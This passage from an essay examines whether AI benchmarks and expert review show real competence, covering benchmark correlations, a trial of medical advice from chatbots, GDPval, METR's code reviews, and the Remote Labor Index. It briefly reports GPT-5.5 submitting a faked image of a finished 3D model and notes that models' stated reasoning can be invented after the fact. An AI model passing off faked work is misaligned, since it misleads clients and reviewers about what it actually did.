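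The review covers only what papers reported, so a benchmark whose makers offered no evidence of validity might still be valid. The reviewers' answers were also partly a matter of opinion. When two of them coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Whether benchmarks with the same label agree

Another way to check a benchmark is to compare its results with those of other benchmarks. For the largest such comparison, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what their makers claimed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, and compared how they ranked the models. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank the models in a similar order, and their rankings should resemble each other more than either resembles the ranking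 from a test of knowledge. The researchers dropped four benchmarks on which the models' scores were bunched together and four with formatting problems, which left 48.

Capability benchmarks named for different abilities agreed with one another about as well as those named for the same ability. A ranking of models by reasoning matched a ranking by knowledge roughly as closely as it matched another ranking by reasoning. Summarisation was the only exception. Single answers showed the same pattern. Predictions of whether a model would get a particular question right were about as accurate when they assumed one underlying ability for reasoning and knowledge as when they assumed two.

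Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem, in that tests with the same label often disagreed. Some correlations between tests of bias, and between tests of refusing harmful requests, were close to zero or negative. A word like "bias" may cover several different things, so Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the tests are badly made. Cronbach and Meehl had warned that when two tests of one construct disagree, the fault may lie in either test or in the construct itself.

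BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, shows how a test can measure something other than its label. A typical item says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct choice is "not answerable." A model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. The ranking of models by BBQ accuracy was closer to their ranking on reasoning benchmarks than to their ranking on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias score that companies report when they release a model. A company that announces progress on bias may therefore have mainly improved its model's reasoning.

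The method of marking also mattered more than the subject. Benchmarks that use a language model to mark free-form answers resembled each other whatever they were supposed to measure. When the researchers estimated both effects together, sharing a format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as sharing a concept (0.275 against 0.138). When they grouped benchmarks only by whether a language model did the marking, sharing a concept no longer predicted agreement.

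Some benchmarks did measure something distinct. Refusal tests check whether a model turns down harmful requests. Over-refusal tests were designed to catch a fault that refusal tests miss, which is wrongly turning down harmless requests, and models that did well on refusal tended to do badly on over-refusal. Having a clear idea of what a test should measure seems to help it measure something that other tests don't.

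The study included only tasks with a single question and answer, so it provides no direct evidence about tests of agents. It also didn't remove the effect of general ability, which could raise a model's scores on every test.

### Whether a broad score is good enough

Someone could reply that this matters little to a buyer. If one general ability lies behind most test results, a benchmark may measure reasoning in particular poorly and still measure how capable a model is well. The shop owner could then pick the model that does best overall.

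Much evidence supports this reply. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and models show the same pattern. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, cites an earlier study of 591 models on twelve tests, in which the average correlation between two tests was 0.73. He then studied Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard from 6 July 2026. It included four "economic" benchmarks, which are meant to resemble paid work: GDPval, two successors to τ-bench, and a test of command-line work. Across the 96 configurations (each a model at a particular effort setting) that had scores on all twelve benchmarks he used, the average correlation was 0.79.

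Zhu tested in two ways whether the economic benchmarks measure anything beyond general ability. His structural test used factor analysis, which looks for groups of scores that rise and fall together more than general ability would explain. By a rule he had set in advance, the economic benchmarks formed no such group. In his predictive test, he hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and using three separate factors instead raised that to 81%.

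The structural test therefore suggests that tests of paid work don't measure a distinct ability, while the predictive test suggests that an average score leaves out useful information. These findings can both be true because, with only 96 configurations, factor analysis can separate out a group of benchmarks only if it differs strongly from the rest, whereas a small improvement in prediction is easier to detect. The three factors also improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks, so the information missing from the average isn't specific to paid work. The improvement is somewhat fragile, since it disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, although those fitted the data less well. Zhu recommends that anyone who claims a benchmark is valid state which of the two tests it passed.

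The 77% is probably the more useful finding for a buyer, because it means a broad score is a good guide to which of two models will do better on a new test. But it doesn't establish that either model is good enough. If every model scored thirty points lower on real tax returns than on the benchmark, the two sets of scores would still be perfectly correlated, even though the models would get many more returns wrong.

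Release date also partly explains the correlations. It accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's general factor, because newer models tend to beat older ones on everything. The correlations are therefore less useful for choosing between two models released in the same month. Zhu also acknowledges that all twelve columns on the leaderboard are tests, so predicting one from the other eleven doesn't show whether any of them predicts performance in professional work.

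Some evidence suggests that tests may not be very good measures of the competence they are named for. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) reports that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI puzzles did not always rank higher on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, Roig (2025) gave 35 model configurations routine office tasks, such as pulling figures out of a database, and found that newer Llama and Qwen models did not always beat their predecessors. Both results are weak evidence, because votes reflect taste as much as usefulness and Roig works for a company that is promoting its own benchmark.

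### Why licensing exams work for people

Finding out whether a test predicts real work requires measuring the work, and researchers have done this for doctors on a large scale. In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors in the United States through 455,120 hospital stays by patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. For each doctor, they had a score on the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) certification exam and a set of "milestone" ratings that supervisors give at the end of training.

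Patients of doctors in the top quarter of exam scores were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days, and 9.3% less likely to be readmitted in that time, than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. Since 3.5% of all patients died within seven days, this comes to about three fewer deaths per thousand stays. The comparison allowed for differences between hospitals and between patients. Supervisors' ratings predicted none of the outcomes. A high overall rating went with a 2.7% higher death rate, a difference well within the range of chance.

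ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) links higher exam scores to fewer patient deaths, but its findings don't fully support the "straight line" it describes from good exam results to good outcomes for patients. The difference in deaths shrank to 3.5% after thirty days, and exam scores had no link with readmissions over that period. The study also can't establish that the knowledge itself saved lives, since doctors who do well in exams may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they work. ABIM sets the exam, so it has an interest in the finding.

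The supervisors' ratings also have some value. *Trainee-Physician Milestones Ratings and Patient Experience Surveys in Early Unsupervised Practice* (Chen, Mylod and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,349 doctors in general and women's medicine. Those with better ratings for professionalism and communication got slightly better marks from their patients about a year later, for example for listening carefully. The evidence on surgeons is mixed. *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Milestone Training Ratings* reports that ratings predict patients' outcomes, but Chen and colleagues cite another study that found no link with deaths or complications.

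Exams and supervisors' ratings seem to measure different things. The review *USMLE step 1 and step 2 CK as indicators of resident performance* describes research on family doctors in which licensing exam scores predicted later exam scores but did not correlate with supervisors' ratings. Desai and colleagues found a similar pattern in AI benchmarks, where results from tests in the same format tended to agree.

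Scores on a written exam can predict patient deaths even though treating patients doesn't involve answering multiple-choice questions. The likely explanation is the same as for the human accountant. Doctors learned the facts in the exam during years of supervised work with patients, alongside skills the exam doesn't test, like noticing that a patient looks worse than the chart suggests. A doctor who learned more of the facts probably learned more of those skills too.

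### Why the correlation may not hold for machines

The link between exam scores and patients' survival depends on the doctors as well as on the exam. A person who can multiply six-figure numbers in their head is probably good at algebra, because people who can do such sums have usually practised algebra too. A pocket calculator multiplies better than any of them but can't do algebra. Similarly, a language model may have learned the facts in a medical exam from textbooks and practice questions without learning what a trainee picks up on the ward.

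This doesn't show that models lack the other skills, and the general factor in benchmark scores suggests that their abilities are correlated to some extent. But Gray and colleagues compared doctors with other doctors. To get the same evidence about AI systems, researchers would have to compare many systems' exam scores with their patients' outcomes.

The bar exam is the best-known professional exam that a model has taken. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it reported that the model had scored 298 out of 400, around the top 10% of test-takers. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites the resulting Forbes headline that GPT-4 had beaten 90% of people trying to pass the bar.

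In 2024 the researcher Eric Martínez re-examined the comparison. The 90% figure compared GPT-4 with people who took the exam in February, when many candidates are retaking it after failing in July. Martínez estimated that GPT-4 did better than about 62% of first-time test-takers. Compared only with people who passed, it was at about the 48th percentile overall and the 15th on the essays.

His correction made GPT-4 look less impressive beside human candidates, but 298 was still a comfortable pass. The larger doubt is whether passing the exam shows competence at legal work. Roig quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who object, "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day." They think such exams give too much weight to what language models are good at. GPT-4 is long out of date, and later models would surely score higher, but the objection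 would still apply.

### A trial of medical advice

Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, also led a study that directly tested whether exam knowledge carries over to practical use. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and asked them to imagine having a medical problem at home. Three doctors had written ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions to consider in each scenario.

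The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups had to consult a language model, a different one for each group (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a website they trusted. Everyone then chose a course of action and named the conditions they had in mind. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with language models playing the patients.

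| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People who consulted a model did no better than people without one at choosing what to do, and they were worse at naming a relevant condition. The group without a model had 1.76 times the odds of naming one.

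The models nearly always named a relevant condition when given the full scenario, but only 66% to 73% of the time in conversation with a person, often because the person had left something out. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out some necessary information. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation on average. Only a third of the suggestions were right, and people chose among them little better than chance. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

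The researchers also tested the models on 236 medical licensing exam questions about the conditions in the users' scenarios. The models mostly scored above the 60% that a human candidate needs to pass, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

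Simulated patients were not much better as a guide to how real people would do. They outperformed real people on average and behaved far more uniformly. In most scenarios, either all ten runs chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. This is a concern for benchmarks like τ-bench, in which a language model plays the customer, because an agent that gets the facts it needs from a simulated customer may not get them from a real one.

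Some of the gap between models and people may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, which favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. Participants were also not ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them better or worse. The models' age is a bigger limitation, because the researchers collected their data between August and October 2024 and all three models are now at least two generations old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether their users would benefit.

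*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service. In more than half of the emergencies tested, the system wrongly advised the patient to see someone within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice also changed, usually towards less urgent care, when the description mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms.

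The same paper argues that exam-style cases begin too late, after somebody has already found out which symptoms matter and written them down in order. Doctors do that work when they take a patient's history, and it is often most of the diagnosis. In a 1975 study, the referral letter and the history were enough for doctors to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients. An accountancy exam leaves out the same kind of work because its questions list every relevant payment, whereas a shop owner may not think to mention that a supplier is abroad. A test of whether an agent can do the accounts would have to include finding out such facts.

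## What review by experts adds, and where it fails

Much of an accountant's work has no answer key. If the shop owner asks for a cash-flow forecast to show the bank, a program can check that the columns add up, but only someone who knows such forecasts can judge whether the assumptions are sensible. So developers also ask qualified people to review an agent's work. The second premise of the argument from verified competence covers these reviewers' judgments as well as test scores. Expert approval isn't always a better guide than test scores. Among newly trained hospital doctors, exam scores predicted patients' deaths, but supervisors' ratings did not.

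### How experts mark work without an answer key

Developers mostly use one of three designs:

- In a *blind comparison*, an expert sees the agent's forecast beside one by a human accountant, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one.
- With a *rubric*, experts write down in advance what a good forecast must contain and how many points each item is worth.
- In an *accept-or-reject decision*, the expert says whether the forecast is good enough to send to the bank.

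A blind comparison is only as demanding as the human work used as the standard, so an agent can beat a careless accountant and still produce a bad forecast. An accept-or-reject decision is closest to what the owner needs to know, but it depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is.

Rubrics make the reasons for a mark explicit. In finance and law, 182 professionals contributed 1,100 questions to Scale Labs' *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*. Each question has 10 to 30 criteria, each worth −10 to +10 points, so harmful advice loses marks. But a rubric can leave out what matters most. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) first tried rubrics on freelance projects for *Remote Labor Index*, but gave them up because a design could satisfy the listed items and still fall short of professional standards.

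### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is probably the best-known comparison of AI work with that of professionals. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and industrial engineers, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. Within each sector, it includes the occupations that earn the most in total and consist mainly of computer work, meaning that GPT-4o classified at least 60% of their tasks as digital.

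Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own past work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished product. Other professionals checked each task five times on average. The typical task takes an expert about seven hours.

For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, graders from each task's occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work. A win means the grader preferred the model's version to the professional's, and a tie means the grader thought them equally good. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt.

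Claude Opus 4.1 came first, with wins or ties in 47.6% of comparisons. GPT-5's win rate was 39% and GPT-4o's was 12.5%. OpenAI ran the test, so a competitor's win makes bias towards OpenAI's own products less of a worry. But ties count in the model's favour, so 47.6% is further from equality with professionals than it sounds. If a model equal to the professionals tied with them in a fifth of comparisons, it would win or tie 60% of the time.

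Work that loses to a professional's can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to look at tasks that GPT-5 had lost. In about half of the ratings, the experts judged GPT-5's work acceptable but weaker than the professional's. In another 23%, they disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's version. In the remaining 29% or so, they judged the work unfit for use, including about 3% where they judged it catastrophic, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis or insulted a customer. If all of GPT-5's wins were usable, roughly 18% of its work overall was unfit for use, including about 2% that was catastrophic. Those two figures matter more to the shop owner than the win rate.

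Artificial Analysis runs a version of GDPval with more recent results. In June 2026, its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* listed Claude Opus 4.8 at 1890 and GPT-5.5 at 1769 on an Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. On the usual Elo scale, a 121-point gap means Opus 4.8 would win about two comparisons in three. The ratings compare models with each other, so they don't show how often either would beat a professional.

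GDPval also leaves out the work of figuring out what is needed. Its requests supply the full context and describe the expected result in detail. When the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. No task involves talking to a colleague or using a company's own software.

### Code that passes its tests

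METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic tests with human review of the same work, which shows directly what reviewers add. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real changes to two large open-source projects. The projects' own programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to make each change. About 38% (±19 percentage points) of the agent's attempts passed the tests those programmers had written.

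METR's researchers then read 15 of the attempts and judged that none was ready to use, including the four that had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting rules, and one had a fault in its main function. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair an attempt that had passed, about a third of the time the whole job had taken.

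That study was small, and METR's own staff did the judging. METR's larger follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used four maintainers, the people who decide which proposed code changes (pull requests, or PRs) to accept, or merge, into a project. The maintainers came from three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 pull requests by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

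METR also mixed in 47 repairs by human programmers that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treats that figure as the highest score anyone could expect, so it adjusts a model's acceptance rate of 34% to 50%. After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their scores on the automatic tests, compared with 35 points before it. Roughly half of the models' repairs that passed the tests would not have been merged.

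Maintainers gave three main reasons for turning down a repair:

- The code was poor, for instance because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.
- The change broke something else.
- It didn't fix the reported problem.

GPT-5 was noticeably worse on code quality than the Anthropic models. METR found a similar gap when it counted any repair that the maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to acceptable, which suggests that they weren't just rejecting good repairs over minor problems.

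METR cautions that each model had a single attempt, whereas a human programmer normally gets comments and revises, and that better instructions might fix many of the faults. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any repair that failed the automatic tests, and found one exception when it checked this on 27 problems. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many more tests that reject correct repairs, though it looked only at problems that OpenAI's model had often failed. If such tests are common, the real gap is smaller than METR's estimate.

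### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index applies the accept-or-reject question to whole freelance projects. Mazeika and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety or Scale AI, collected 240 projects, mainly by buying samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork. The projects include animations, building plans, product designs and web games. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

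Three reviewers saw the client's brief, the freelancer's finished work and the agent's version of each project. They judged whether the agent's version met the brief as well as the freelancer's did and whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority vote decided the result. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%).

Many of the failures were obvious. About 18% of the agents' deliverables had corrupt or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete. In one typical case, a video lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. The quality was too low in 46% of the deliverables.

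The best rate had risen to 16.1% by July 2026, according to *Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026). The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* attributes that score to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, adds that US export controls interrupted the evaluation, so Fable 5 was tested on only 218 of the 240 projects. If it had failed the other 22, its rate would still have been 14.6%. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, against $50 for the other two models, because it costs more to run.

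### Why the two benchmarks disagree

GPT-5 took both tests in 2025. It beat professionals in 39% of GDPval's comparisons and completed 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Tasks from 44 office occupations | Freelance projects, many in design, video and 3D |
| Median time for a professional | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Question for the reviewer | Which version is better? | Would a client accept this as readily as the human version? |
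| Does the reviewer know which version is human? | Not officially | Yes |
| Average time per review | 109 minutes | 11 minutes |

The difference between the questions can't explain much of the gap. If anything, GDPval's question is harder, because a usable forecast still loses when the professional's is better.

Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of tasks. GDPval tasks largely involve producing documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models do fairly well. Mazeika and colleagues deliberately left out content writing because AI systems could already do many such projects, so including them would have revealed little. The agents' few successes were mainly in audio, images, report writing and simple data graphics. An agent can therefore write a good market report but fail to draw a floor plan that matches the client's sketch.

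Project length also matters, since models did worse on GDPval's longer tasks too. The review method may have lowered scores on the Remote Labor Index as well. Its reviewers knew which version was the freelancer's and were told to stop and fail the agent's version as soon as they found a critical flaw. Reviewers sometimes reject human work too, as METR's maintainers did with about a third of the human repairs. If a second freelancer did the same projects and reviewers judged the results in the same way, it would be clearer how much of the agents' low scores is due to strict review.

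Newer benchmarks vary just as widely. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) covers fields such as chip design, quantitative trading and cybersecurity, and reports that the best model scores only 12%. For a shop owner, whether the benchmark includes anything like bookkeeping matters more than the overall score.

### How often reviewers agree

Reviewers who accept most of an agent's work will often agree by chance. Suppose two accountants independently review the same 100 tax returns prepared by an AI agent. Each accepts 90, and they reach the same verdict on 90 of the 100. If each had accepted 90% at random without reading anything, both would have accepted about 81 and both would have rejected about one, so they would have agreed on about 82 by chance.

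A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the two accountants it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. They agreed to accept 85 returns and to reject five. They disagreed on the other ten, and each accepted five that the other rejected. Each accountant therefore accepted half of the returns that the other rejected.

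The raw rate of agreement between reviewers becomes less informative as an agent improves. Two reviewers who each accept 98% of outputs will agree 96% of the time by chance, even if neither can spot a faulty one. Kappa is also unstable here, because a couple of disagreements can change it a lot. It helps to know how many outputs each reviewer rejected and how many both rejected.

GDPval's graders agreed about 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues counted it as half an agreement when only one of two graders called a tie. They argue that kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement, is less suited to their data because a win, a tie and a loss form an ordered scale, though a weighted version of kappa exists for such scales. Graders would agree 50% of the time if they chose at random between a win and a loss, and 56% if they chose at random among all three verdicts. Correcting for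 chance under these assumptions puts the graders' agreement between 0.34 and 0.42.

Random disagreement of this size has little effect on an average over 220 tasks with nine verdicts each. A shop owner who hires one accountant to check one forecast has no other verdicts to average with that one.

The Remote Labor Index reports 94.4% agreement between reviewers, but this too is weaker evidence than it seems. If each reviewer accepted 3% of the agents' work, they would agree about 94% of the time by chance. If each accepted 10%, chance agreement would be 82%, and 94.4% would be well above it.

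The audits behind the Remote Labor Index are better evidence than the agreement rate. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every deliverable that reviewers had accepted. Two of them also judged a random sample of 50 cases and found none in which reviewers had wrongly rejected an agent's work. With no errors in n checks, the highest error rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n),

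or 5.8% for 50 checks. That is still a lot when the success rate is only 2.5%. If reviewers had wrongly rejected 5% of the failed projects, the true success rate would have been about three times as high as the reported one. By the same formula, an owner who wants to be confident that an agent errs on fewer than 1% of returns needs about 300 checked returns without a mistake.

Reviewers sometimes disagree because their tastes differ. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human repairs, yet rated human repairs on average 90% of the way to acceptable. They mostly agreed that the code was close, but disagreed about whether the remaining details mattered.

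### Polished work

Reviewers judge what they can see, so they can miss a bad calculation in a neat document. 新智元 reports that GPT-5.5 submitted a faked picture of the finished object in one 3D modelling project from the Remote Labor Index. A reviewer could discover the problem only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape.

GDPval's results also suggest that graders gave considerable weight to appearance. Claude Opus 4.1, which came first overall, stood out for its layout and formatting, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files for visual faults and avoid excess wording, among other things, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Graders had good reason to reward formatting, since it is part of professional work, but a buyer can't tell from a win rate how much of the improvement was in the substance.

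Reviews on the Remote Labor Index took 11 minutes on average because most of the failures were obvious. Mazeika and colleagues expect reviews to take longer, and reviewers to agree less often, as the agents' work gets closer to acceptable. Once an agent no longer delivers corrupt files, a reviewer has to look for mistakes in work that seems competent, such as a forecast that counts sales tax as income.

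### The time that review takes

Careful review uses up much of the time that an agent saves. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who lets a model try a task, reviews the result and redoes the work if it isn't good enough. If M is the model's time, R the review time, H the time the professional would need alone and w the chance that the model's version wins, the expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H.

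On average, a professional took 404 minutes to do a job alone and 109 minutes to review the model's attempt. GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as a professional, so its attempt took about 4.5 minutes. It had a win rate of 39%, so the professional would have to redo the job the other 61% of the time. The expected total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, which saves 44 minutes over working alone. With GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of the time, the same procedure takes longer than working alone. A model as fast as GPT-5 has to win more than about 28% of the time to save any time.

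This calculation somewhat underestimates the models, since a professional could often repair a losing version instead of starting again. It also leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses, which skews the result in the models' favor.

By the same figures, an agent as fast as GPT-5 could produce about 24 more pieces of work in the 109 minutes that one review takes. The owner can hire two dozen reviewers, leave the agent idle most of the time, or stop checking every piece, as most businesses would be tempted to do.

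An agent can also be more skilled than its reviewers. An accountant who has never dealt with foreign tax can't properly review a return full of it, and is in much the same position as Goldman's novice. The problem is less severe when reviewers know the subject unusually well, such as when researchers judge an AI-run version of their own study.

### Deference to the system

In GDPval and METR's second study, reviewers were not told which work came from a model, so they had little opportunity to defer to it, although in GDPval Grok's work sometimes mentioned Grok by name. At work, a reviewer usually knows which work is the agent's and has often seen it get many cases in a row right, as when a physician reviews an agent's prescriptions one after another.

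Even experts can accept a machine's suggestion over their own evidence, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and his colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group rated only about 20% correctly, and the most experienced group about 46%.

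Reviewers don't always defer. METR told its maintainers that the code had passed automatic tests, and they still rejected about half of it. But they knew the projects well, and they had a reason to look closely because METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. An employee who has to approve 200 returns by Friday is under pressure to skim them.

A reviewer who accepts whatever the agent produces adds no more evidence than the guru's followers in Goldman's example. Agreement rates between reviewers won't reveal this, because two deferential reviewers will agree almost all the time. An owner could test for it by adding returns with known mistakes to the pile and counting how many the reviewer catches.

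### Stronger forms of review

Reviewers can check how an agent did the work as well as the result. In its 2025 study, METR excluded several runs because the agent had come across the human programmer's solution online. A reviewer who saw only the finished code might have taken those runs for honest successes. Scale Labs reports that models answering finance and law questions often reach the right conclusion through incomplete or opaque reasoning. An agent that gets the right total on a tax return for the wrong reason may well get next year's total wrong. The record of which files a model opened and what it changed is usually better evidence than its stated reasoning, which can be made up afterwards to justify the answer, but reading that record makes an already slow review take longer.

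A second reviewer can catch what the first one missed. When new experts reviewed GPT-5's losses in GDPval, 23% of their ratings reversed the original verdict. If two accountants each catch 80% of faulty returns and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 4%. In practice, accountants have similar training and tend to overlook the same things. If the second catches only half of what the first missed, 10% of the faulty returns still get through. A second review also doubles the cost, so it makes most sense for returns where a mistake would be expensive.

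AI systems can do some of the reviewing, but the evidence on how well they do it is mixed. On Scale Labs' rubrics, a language model agreed with human experts 80.2% of the time, about as often as two experts agreed with each other (79.6%). Those decisions are narrow, such as whether an answer mentions a particular risk. OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval, which compares whole pieces of work, agreed with human graders 66% of the time, while human graders agreed with each other 71% of the time. The automated grader was less reliable on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own output.

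AI judges did much worse on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety adjusted them to match human verdicts on older models, then tested them on newer ones. The judges ranked the models in roughly the right order, but 新智元 reports that they overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate by a factor of almost 3 and Opus 4.8's by a factor of about 2.5. To judge a 3D model or a video, a reviewer has to open it in the right software and explore it, and AI judges are weak at this for the same reason agents are.

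AI review seems more useful while the work is in progress. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* attributes the latest results to both the models and stronger software around them. According to 新智元, that software includes a second agent that acts as a demanding client. It opens the files, takes screenshots, compares them with the brief and sends the work back until it finds no more faults or the money runs out. The Center believes this review turned extra spending into better work, but the models and budgets also changed, so the results don't isolate the review's effect.

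If an agent revises its work until an AI critic finds no more faults, the faults that remain will mainly be ones the critic can't detect. A human reviewer who then relies on a similar AI tool is likely to miss them too. The final check therefore has to include something the critic couldn't do, such as turning a 3D model around or phoning a supplier to ask whether an invoice is real.

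## What judgement in unfamiliar situations is, and why tests can miss it

Suppose a bookkeeping agent earned its test score honestly, the test measured bookkeeping, and accountants approved of the agent's work. The third premise of the argument from verified competence could still fail, because the agent will sometimes face situations unlike any in the test. For example, an invoice might arrive from a regular supplier in the usual format and for the usual amount, but with a new bank account number. If the agent pays it, as it does every week, the money may go to a thief.

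Here, an unfamiliar situation is one that differs from those in the agent's training and tests in a way that changes the right action. For example, a new account number on an invoice makes the situation unfamiliar, but a new typeface doesn't. Judgement is the ability to work out what matters and what to do, including whether to act at all, when no available rule or precedent settles the case. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have described something like this ability, though they emphasise different parts of it.

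### Why rules are not enough

The owner could give the agent a rule to phone the supplier whenever the supplier's bank details change. Suppose that next month the account number is the same but the name on the account is slightly different, perhaps because of a merger or another fraud. The agent would have to decide whether that counts as a change of details. The owner could write a second rule about when to apply the first, but the agent would then have to decide whether the second rule covers the case.

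Immanuel Kant saw in the eighteenth century that if applying a rule always required another rule, the regress would never end. At some point a person must simply see whether a case falls under a rule (Allison, 2001, *Kant's Theory of Taste*). Kant called this capacity judgement and thought that people could practise it but not learn it from instruction. He wrote that a doctor might know many excellent medical rules and still blunder because he can't tell which of them fits the patient.

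Kant later distinguished two forms of judgement. *Determinative* judgement is deciding whether a case falls under a given rule, as when the agent works out whether a new name is a change of details. *Reflective* judgement is finding a rule for a case when none is given. Allison argues that ordinary judgements about the world involve some of both.

The regress argument means that an agent can know every rule in the tax code, and recite them all in an exam, without being able to tell which one applies. It doesn't prove that machines lack judgement, because it applies to anyone who follows written rules, including human accountants. A language model also learns mostly from examples, which Kant thought sharpen judgement.

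### Routine and adaptive experts

Some human experts have the same limitation. *Two Courses of Expertise* (Hatano and Inagaki, 1984) describes "routine experts", who carry out a procedure quickly, accurately and almost automatically, but only while the materials and conditions stay the same. "Adaptive experts" also understand why the procedure works. Hatano and Inagaki imagine an amateur gardener who grows African violets in a greenhouse that controls its own temperature and humidity. The gardener may keep raising perfect plants without knowing what the flowers need or what the fertiliser contains. A farmer who grows rice outdoors has to cope with unusual weather and plant disease, and gradually learns enough about plants to save a crop in a bad year.

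Hatano and Inagaki suggest how to recognise the farmer's kind of understanding. Adaptive experts can explain why a procedure works or, if they can't put it into words, can at least tell which variations would work, or change the procedure when conditions change.

A routine expert's skill can look much broader than it is. Hatano's research group found that the best abacus users could repeat a series of 15 digits forwards or backwards, because they pictured the digits on an imaginary abacus. But their memory for letters and the names of fruit was ordinary. Anyone who tested them only on numbers would have concluded that they had remarkable memories in general.

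A benchmark can resemble the greenhouse, where the gardener and the farmer grow equally good plants while conditions are steady, and only a broken thermostat would show the difference between them. Hatano and Inagaki suspected that people become adaptive experts when conditions vary naturally, when mistakes do little enough harm to allow experiments, and when those around them value understanding. They admitted they had little evidence. It would also be rash to apply these conditions to training AI systems, because their theory assumes that people are born with a wish to understand what they are doing.

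### Skill and the ability to acquire it

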